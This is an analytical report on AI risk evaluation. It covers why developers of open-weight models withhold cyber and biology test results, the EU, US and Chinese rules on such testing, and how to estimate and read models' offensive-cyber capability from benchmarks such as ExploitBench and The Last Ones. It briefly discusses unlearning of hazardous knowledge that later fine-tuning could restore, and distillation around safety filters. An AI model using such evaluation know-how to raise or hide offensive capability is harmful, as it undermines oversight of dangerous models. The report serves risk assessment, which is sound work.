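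The problem seems worse for a developer that hopes to show its model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also notes that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still could not confidently rule out that it might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If even extensive testing cannot settle whether a model is safe, a developer might conclude that a low score would only create false confidence.

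Krueger's point makes low scores less reassuring, but it supports testing just as much. A high score is a warning that a developer will miss if it runs no test. A developer with an uncertain low score should publish it and state its limits, as Reflection did when it reported how much refusals had lowered Beam's result on one question set.

Developers also don't apply the same standard to general scores. They publish coding results even though coding benchmarks have validity problems too. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI then gave the model a private software test that could not have leaked into its training data, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

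Refusal tests would not be an adequate substitute for capability tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark that looked at protein sequences generated by language models. In that benchmark, how readily a model refused was a poor guide to how risky its sequences were.

### Poor results could harm the developer

DeepSeek's silence is the main public example of this reason, although the company did not say this was why. Chang and Hsiao report experts' view that Chinese firms keep quiet about risks to avoid eroding market confidence. They add that it is hard to get Chinese regulators and investors to accept risky models. By contrast, Sarah Sun, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, says American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk assessments, partly to help them raise money.

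Developers have an incentive not to publish cyber and biology test results, and it is strongest when a developer would be the only one publishing. If one company reports that its model gives expert-level advice on dangerous pathogens and its rivals report nothing, the company that reported honestly may look more reckless than its rivals. Requiring all developers to publish would remove much of that disadvantage.

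Legal caution could even lead a company not to test at all, though this is also an inference. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* argues that developers are responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee. A company might hope that having no test results would let it claim it foresaw nothing. That defence is weak because the paper's published findings already make biological misuse foreseeable, even to a developer that hasn't run its own tests.

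Developers can also have a commercial reason to publish cyber results, because defenders want models that are good at finding flaws. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published its high cyber scores. There is no comparable market for models that score highly on weapons-related biology, which may be another reason developers publish cyber results more readily.

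Fear of bad publicity explains why developers leave test results unpublished better than any other reason, but it doesn't justify withholding them, because poor results are the ones other people most need to know about. A developer may have run the tests and disliked the results, which is a reason not to treat missing results as good news.

### What the law requires

Developers may also leave out the tests because, in some places and for some models, no rule requires them. This is an inference from the law, not an explanation that developers give. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

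| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | Cyber and biology tests | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including open-weight models | Requires evaluation but names neither subject | No general duty |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Developers that sign it | Requires both | Summary, where necessary to manage the risk |
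| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Requires risk assessment but prescribes no test | Summary, from the larger companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Main duties begin in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Prescribes no test | Safety framework |
| White House framework | Voluntary | Some closed-weight models, reportedly no open-weight ones | Cyber review | None reported |
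| Chinese rules | In force | Mainly providers of public AI services | Focus on political content and social stability | No general duty |
| Bills in the US Congress | Not passed | Nobody yet | Would set up federal evaluations | None yet |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models with the widest effects, to evaluate them. Recital 114, an explanatory passage published by the European Commission, adds that this should happen before a model first goes on the market, and that either the company or independent testers may do it.

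The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is classified as having systemic risk by default if its training used at least 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can present evidence that the model poses no such risk. The Act frees open-source models from some paperwork, but those with systemic risk must still meet all the obligations.

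It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model reaches the threshold. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Pretraining alone therefore reached about a third of the threshold. But the guidelines count all training that adds to a model's capabilities, and Beam's reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 processors for four weeks. If each processor averaged 2.6 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around a tenth of such chips' peak rate, reinforcement learning would supply the rest. Beam may well be over the threshold, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

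The Act does not list the tests, but the code of practice sets requirements for companies that sign its safety chapter. These companies must always consider CBRN and cyber offence among a model's risks, and must evaluate the model for both with state-of-the-art methods. Evaluators must try as hard as a realistic attacker would, which can include training the model further. Companies must also bring in independent evaluators. If a company searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

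The code has a lighter route for models that are no more dangerous than one already judged acceptable. This route can remove the need for outside evaluators and a public summary, but the developer still has to run small benchmarks relevant to each risk, including cyber and biology. The new model must score no higher than the older one, apart from negligible differences. The route is therefore unlikely to help a model that sets new records among open-weight models.

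A developer can comply with these rules without publishing any biology scores. It sends the full results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must publish a summary only as far as doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk, and that summary need contain only a high-level description. So when a European release has no public biology results, a reader can't conclude that the developer ran no test or broke the law.

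Companies do not have to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and can expect closer scrutiny. A developer outside the EU may also explicitly exclude European use. If another company then builds the model into a product for the European market, that company becomes responsible for the model. The duty to test an open-weight model could therefore pass to a company that had no part in training it.

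The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, while older models have until August 2027. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and have a model taken off the market (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

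EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, and 3% of that is about $3 million, so the limit for a company of that size would be €15 million. CAISI also reports that investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion in July 2026. Losing access to the European market would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

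**The United States.** Zhang observes that governments have mostly required transparency about CBRN and cyber risks without prescribing tests. California's SB 53 is an example. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments and the results. SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, but Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far too low for these extra duties to apply.

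SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also treats biology and cyber differently. It includes expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. Its cyber clause covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs using an open-weight model may fall outside it. A company could follow the law closely and still have little reason to publish ordinary cyber test results.

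New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. If a developer's compliance documents don't mention the act in December 2026, that isn't evidence of a breach, because these requirements won't yet apply.

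The Next Web reported in summer 2026 that a new White House framework provided for voluntary cyber-risk reviews of certain closed-weight models but did not yet cover open-weight models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI news publication Transformer, describes the three main proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, when the government can still prevent an open-weight model from spreading.

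Chinese developers face testing requirements, but for risks other than cyber and biological misuse. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services to the public have had to pass security assessments if their services could influence public opinion. According to Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. The Cyberspace Administration of China has also warned of AI escaping human control in a governance framework, but the framework is guidance and does not oblige developers to publish cyber or biology scores.

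### What companies have promised

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks. Four more joined later. By 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhang found that nearly all the published policies set thresholds for both CBRN and cyber capabilities. A company needs some kind of test to tell whether its model has crossed a threshold.

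Readers can hold a developer to these promises even where the law doesn't require testing. Z.ai signed them in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Two years later it released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web, and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. The company also helped write Tse and colleagues' general framework for open-weight models, which recommends testing what an attacker could extract through fine-tuning. Given that record, readers had reason to expect cyber results for GLM-5.2, whether or not a law required them.

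## Estimating cyber capability from general scores

When a developer publishes no cyber results, a reader may still have the model's scores in software engineering, mathematics and science. These scores help separate weak models from strong ones in cyber, but they are much less useful for comparing the strongest models. In 2026, estimates of those models' cyber capability based on general scores could have been too high or too low.

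### One factor behind many scores

The argument for estimating comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, general intelligence. Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the main common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. In his data on 19 models and five benchmarks, it accounted for 90%.

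Krakauer found this factor with principal component analysis. The analyst puts every benchmark on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The share of the total variance that this sum captures shows how well one number summarizes all the scores.

The share of variance that one factor explains depends on which models and benchmarks the analyst includes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used more varied benchmarks, including video, computer use and games, and the first component explained about half.

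None of these figures directly concerns cyber. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 general benchmarks into one capability score, then compared how 26 chat models ranked on that score and on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.875 for biology, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. (The published figures are negative because Ren and colleagues counted dangerous knowledge against a model's safety.) The amount of computing used in training predicted the cyber ranking about equally well.

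That is good evidence that larger and generally better models know more about security. But WMDP tests only knowledge. The models in the study also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and almost any test would score the larger of those two higher.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. They first used a model's release date to forecast its general rating on a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a Cybench score. When they tested the second step on six older benchmarks, none of them about cyber, the typical error was about 8 percentage points.

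Pimpale and colleagues forecast Cybench scores for January 2026 of 55% with simple tools and 66% with the best available ones. By June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview had nearly reached the benchmark's ceiling. The model came out in April, three months after the forecast date, so the comparison is not a strict test, but it suggests that the forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

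### How much uncertainty a correlation leaves

A correlation of 0.9 sounds as if it would settle the matter, but it leaves a large error. Suppose the scores of a group of models have a certain spread, measured as a standard deviation. Someone who knows nothing about a particular model can only guess the group's average, and the typical error equals that spread. If general scores correlate with cyber scores at r, a reader who uses them can reduce the typical error to

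remaining spread = √(1 − r²) × original spread

For r = 0.9, this is √(1 − 0.81) = √0.19, or about 0.44, so knowing the general score removes a little over half of the uncertainty.

| Correlation r | Variance explained, r² | Spread that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 18% | 90% |
| 0.73 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.86 | 74% | 51% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 31% |

If cyber scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a correlation of 0.9 with general scores leaves a typical prediction error of about 8.7 points. A 95% range extends roughly twice that in each direction, so for a prediction of 40% it runs from 23% to 57%. On ExploitBench, the exploit-development benchmark, that range would stretch almost from GLM-5.2's score to Mythos Preview's.

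Published correlations between individual benchmarks are mostly below 0.9. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. The formula assumes a linear correlation, so rank correlations give only a rough answer. Individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at a median of 0.90, partly because the index is calculated from them. Even so, the lowest correlation with the index was 0.46.

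The 0.90 figure is also of little use for judging cyber capability. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build its cyber index.

### Why the correlation falls near the top

Correlations between test scores are higher when the models compared differ widely in capability. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. A reader assessing a new open-weight model usually wants to place it among recent, strong models, where the differences are much smaller.

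The effect is easy to calculate. Take the correlation of 0.9 again and call the total variance in cyber scores 1. General capability accounts for 0.81 of it and everything else for 0.19. Now keep only the top models, and suppose that their general capability varies a third as much as before. Variance is the square of spread, so general capability now contributes 0.81/9 = 0.09. The other causes still contribute 0.19. The new correlation is

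r = √(0.09 / (0.09 + 0.19)) ≈ 0.57

In the example with a 20-point spread, the typical error is still 8.7 points. But the top models' cyber scores have a spread of only 10.6 points, so estimating them from general scores is little better than giving every top model the same estimate.

Krakauer's data show such a fall in correlation. He grouped models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group is small and Krakauer treats such results as provisional, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Some of the fall comes from benchmarks that newer models had nearly mastered, where scores differed too little to correlate strongly with other scores.

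More recently, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by two points on Epoch AI's general index in May 2026 and by five on its cyber index in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two scales are comparable, but each general score has an uncertainty range of about ten points, so differences this small deserve little weight in either index.

### What GLM-5.2's general scores concealed

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 reports general and cyber scores for the same models, which allows a direct check of how well general scores predict cyber capability. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, a closed-weight model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April.

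| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 | −2.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
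| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber, capture the flag | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
| ExploitBench | Cyber, exploit development | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |

Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, although the models look equal in the first two rows. The 1.5-point difference on GPQA Diamond is smaller than the margin of error on either score, and GLM-5.2 is ahead in mathematics.

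Saturation, the bunching of scores near a benchmark's maximum, causes much of this. In the item response model from the first section, multiplying the odds of success by five raises a 20% chance to 56%, a gain of 36 points. The same improvement raises a 91.4% chance to only 98.2%, because it was already close to 100%.

But Mythos Preview did not reach 98.2% on GPQA Diamond, so the shape of the curve can't be the whole explanation. Some benchmarks have faulty questions that even a perfect model would get wrong or answer correctly only by luck, and Epoch AI points out that such benchmarks can be saturated well below 100%. Mythos Preview's advantage may also really be smaller in science than in software and cyber. The scores alone can't separate these explanations.

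Saturated cyber benchmarks can hide differences between models. Epoch AI found that early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview made the two look alike because they relied on cyber benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Mythos Preview later showed a clear lead in exploit development on harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench.

PortBench did far better as a warning. It is a software engineering test, so it counts as a general score, but it still had plenty of room at the top, and CAISI has never published its tasks. It also requires long practical work with code, as exploit development does. Four models in CAISI's results have scores on both PortBench and ExploitBench:

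| Model | GPQA Diamond | PortBench | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 78.0 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 80.1 | 57.2 | 65.6 |

These four models rank in the same order on PortBench and ExploitBench, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.90. The correlation between GPQA Diamond and ExploitBench is about 0.36. Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that models with similar general scores can differ widely on a cyber test even when the correlation is high. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by two points on PortBench and by more than 16 on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 leads on the capture-the-flag challenges, so a general score could not have predicted which model was better on both cyber tests.

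### Training can change cyber skill separately

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores on different tests rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once.

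General and cyber capability may be deeply linked, so that a strong general model will be strong in cyber whatever its developer intended. Alternatively, the link may depend on developers' training choices, in which case one developer can neglect cyber while another trains heavily for it, and their general scores may not reveal which did which. Past benchmark data look much the same either way, but the difference matters when a developer does something unusual.

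Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent view in the second component of its data, the largest pattern left after removing general capability. Models that scored high on this component did well at long tasks with computer tools but worse on video and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on long tasks with tools. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

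*CyberGym* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, in which AI agents had to reproduce known software flaws from a short description. Three open-weight models specially trained for SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software faults, did well on that test but solved at most 2% of the CyberGym tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%. The specialised models had only 32 billion parameters, so their size may explain part of the difference.

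*Cyber-Zero* (2025) offers a fairer comparison. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained for complex software engineering, scored lower on every cyber benchmark in the study than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and family. Training on cyber tasks raised models' scores substantially. These are small models from 2025, and software training may transfer better in the much larger models of late 2026, but a high software engineering score does not guarantee cyber skill.

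General scores can also underestimate a model's cyber capability, which is the more worrying error for someone judging misuse. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open-weight model trained for security work that performs competitively with much larger models on security benchmarks. Its developers also ran ten general benchmarks to check that the training had not damaged its other abilities. If such training succeeds, cyber scores rise while general scores hardly change. Epoch AI likewise warns that a highly specialised model can score low on Epoch's general index and still be very capable in its own field.

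Large models can change this way too. For example, cyber skill jumped unexpectedly from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Even a developer who knows a model's general scores and how it was trained can misjudge its cyber skill.

### Lags in general and in cyber

Another way to estimate cyber capability is to use the number of months by which open-weight models trail closed-weight ones. If this lag were the same in every subject, a reader could find the closed-weight model that matches a new open-weight model on general scores and assume that the two also match in cyber.

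Assessors count lags in different ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed-weight model first had an equal or higher score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By that method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Counting to 3 December instead adds 29 days, for a lag of 93 days, although the model had not changed.

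The table gives the main estimates. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to particular closed-weight models, and its lags here run from their release to GLM-5.2's.

| Assessor and date | Open-weight model | Scope | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, average | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January, average | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, including cyber | 8 months |
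| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General, including cyber | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in general capability, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the reverse. Applying Epoch AI's four-month general lag to cyber would have overestimated GLM-5.3's cyber capability, and applying CAISI's six-month lag would have underestimated GLM-5.2's.

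Part of the disagreement comes from the date to which the lag is counted. On the cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Those two models came out on 5 March and 23 April, six to seven months before Epoch AI's October analysis. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Counted to that day, the lag is about four to six months, much closer to CAISI's cyber figure for GLM-5.2.

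Epoch AI's general and cyber estimates also cover different models and months. Its four-month figure is an average over early 2026, before GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 existed. The gap may simply have widened by autumn, in cyber and elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 study in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months on furniture assembly, a test of visual and spatial reasoning. That is one narrow benchmark, but it shows that lags of this length also occur outside cyber.

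CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 are more comparable because they have the same model, assessor and date. They still aren't independent, since CAISI's overall index includes cyber tasks. If GLM-5.2 was relatively strong in cyber, removing those tasks would probably make its general lag longer than six months and widen the difference between the two figures.

The choice of benchmarks can affect a model's estimated lag more than any difference between general and cyber capability. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of two months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while CAISI's implied eight. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. On one of these, PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the other, a test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46% and 79%. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, they were only six points apart.

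Training on test questions (contamination) or tuning a model towards well-known tests may contribute to such differences. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers tune more aggressively, which would make the general gap look smaller than it is. Private tests reduce this problem, which could help to explain why Epoch AI's general lag is shorter than CAISI's. Tuning could also affect CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.2, because CAISI's main software test was private while both of its main cyber benchmarks were public. There is no direct evidence that Z.ai tuned GLM-5.2 towards public cyber tasks, but if it did, the model's cyber lag would look shorter than it is.

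Measurement error also makes the lag uncertain. In Epoch AI's May data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range runs from just below GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Models on the same index probably share some of this error, which would make the lag less uncertain than the range implies, but the error could still easily produce a two-month difference between estimates. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some cyber scores come from only a few tests.

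Other cyber estimates are similar. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open models about 5.7 months behind in spring 2026, based on 291 tasks. General estimates range from two to eight months. Together, the studies don't support a fixed correction for cyber, such as adding two months.

### Making a usable estimate

A reader who has no better evidence can still roughly estimate an open-weight model's cyber capability from its score on a general benchmark. The best benchmark for this has private tasks that involve long, practical work with software, and even the top models score well below its maximum. The reader then finds closed-weight models with similar scores and looks up their cyber results. Using several models is safer than using one, as the divergence between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview shows.

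The estimate should be a range that allows for at least two or three months of progress in either direction, since the general and cyber lags above differ by about that much. In Lyptus Research's data, the length of cyber task that models can complete, measured by how long it takes a human, has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, an error of two months changes the estimated task length by about 28%, and an error of three months changes it by about 44%.

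Progress in cyber capability has not been that smooth, however. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. In Mantell and Stewart's figures, it scored eight points above GPT-5.4, released only a month earlier. An open-weight model that made a similar jump could be far more capable at cyber tasks than its general scores would suggest.

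Test conditions can shift the result further. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks of 10.5 hours with a budget of ten million tokens, compared with 3.1 hours with two million. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. In *CyberGym*, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% to 22% when it reasoned at length. An estimate of cyber capability therefore needs to include the token budget and settings of the tests it relies on.

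High general scores are a good reason to expect substantial cyber skill and to test for it promptly. Middling scores are weaker evidence that a model lacks cyber skill, because specialised training can raise that skill without raising general scores, and anyone can give an open-weight model such training after release.

### Whether the same works for biology

There is much less published evidence for estimating biology capability. Epoch AI has separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cyber, but none for biology, and none of the lag estimates above measures biological weapons capability.

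The best support is the correlation of 0.875 that Ren and colleagues found between general capability and weapons-related biology knowledge. This is slightly higher than their figure for cyber but has the same weaknesses, because the models dated from 2024 or earlier and differed enormously in size, and the test was multiple-choice. By the formula above, knowing a model's general score would still leave about 48% of the original spread in biology scores, and a larger share among top models.

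Developers can also deliberately try to break the link between general scores and dangerous capabilities. Ren and colleagues describe WMDP as a way to measure techniques such as unlearning, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. If unlearning worked, the model would still have high general scores but would score low on dangerous biology. Outsiders could not tell from the general scores that this had happened, or whether later fine-tuning had restored the knowledge.

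General biology scores are closer to the subject but not reliably better predictors. Beam had middling results on general biology tests but strong results on dangerous pathogens. No published correlation links general scores to how much a model helps a novice with practical laboratory work, so a reader who has only general scores should record the model's biological uplift as unknown.

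## Reading the results of cyber tests

Direct cyber tests give better evidence than estimates from general scores, and by December 2026 several organisations had published results for the strongest open-weight models. These results can look inconsistent. For instance, GLM-5.2 matched closed-weight models that were four months older on one kind of test and nearly seven months older on another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in task length, in how testers count successes and in the conditions in which the models work.

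### Short tasks and long attacks

In its July 2026 study, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed-weight models on 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges. Of the short tasks, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

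GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks, at all four difficulty levels, as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lags were shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lags were longer on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed-weight models for cyber even when new. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

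A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. If a model has the same chance p of completing each of the 32 steps, and a run ends at the first failure, the chance of completing all of them is p^32.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 27 | 72% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |

The second and third models would score only three percentage points apart on a test of single steps, but the second would finish the whole attack almost three times as often. Real runs are more complicated, because a model can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

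AISI could not tell from the stall whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation. Irregular gave the model three sets of tests: Atomic Tasks (short technical problems), CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) and FrontierCyber (open-ended research on real targets). GLM-5.2 solved three of the Atomic Tasks and showed technical depth similar to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, where those three models did better. It often completed an early stage and then failed to build on it.

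Two testers with different tasks found the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of AISI's range. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks when estimating the lag, because it has only a few ranges. For judging misuse, the short tasks are more relevant to how much a model could help a skilled attacker who plans the operation and gives it individual problems, while the ranges are more relevant to what the model could do alone.

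AISI also compared costs, using the prices that developers advertise:

| Cost measure | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
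| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

The last two rows are more useful because they compare the cost of achieving the same success. A range run costs money whether or not the model makes progress. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek V4 Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but that would achieve little if all 71 stopped at the same point.

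### What Kimi K3's scores mean

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights, when the model was available only through a service. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exploit scores to one decimal place.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
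| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

In the first row, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without completing any of the exploits. All of its score came from stages before arbitrary code execution, the last and most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. An assessment that reports only the total could be misread as saying that the model exploited a third of the flaws, and it leaves out whether the model completed any exploits, which matters most to an attacker.

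A model that scores zero out of 41 may still be able to solve such tasks occasionally. If Kimi K3 had a 7% chance of solving each task, it would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. The tasks also all concern one piece of software, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved several Atomic Tasks, including some that involved exploiting browsers.

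The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, a practice called distillation. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused the company of doing this. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers would teach general skills and coding but little about exploits. Distillation could therefore explain why Kimi K3 has strong general scores and weak cyber scores. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into cyber training, and readers cannot tell from the test results which explanation is right.

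### One success in ten attempts

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. Ten runs are too few to conclude that the model succeeds 10% of the time.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^10

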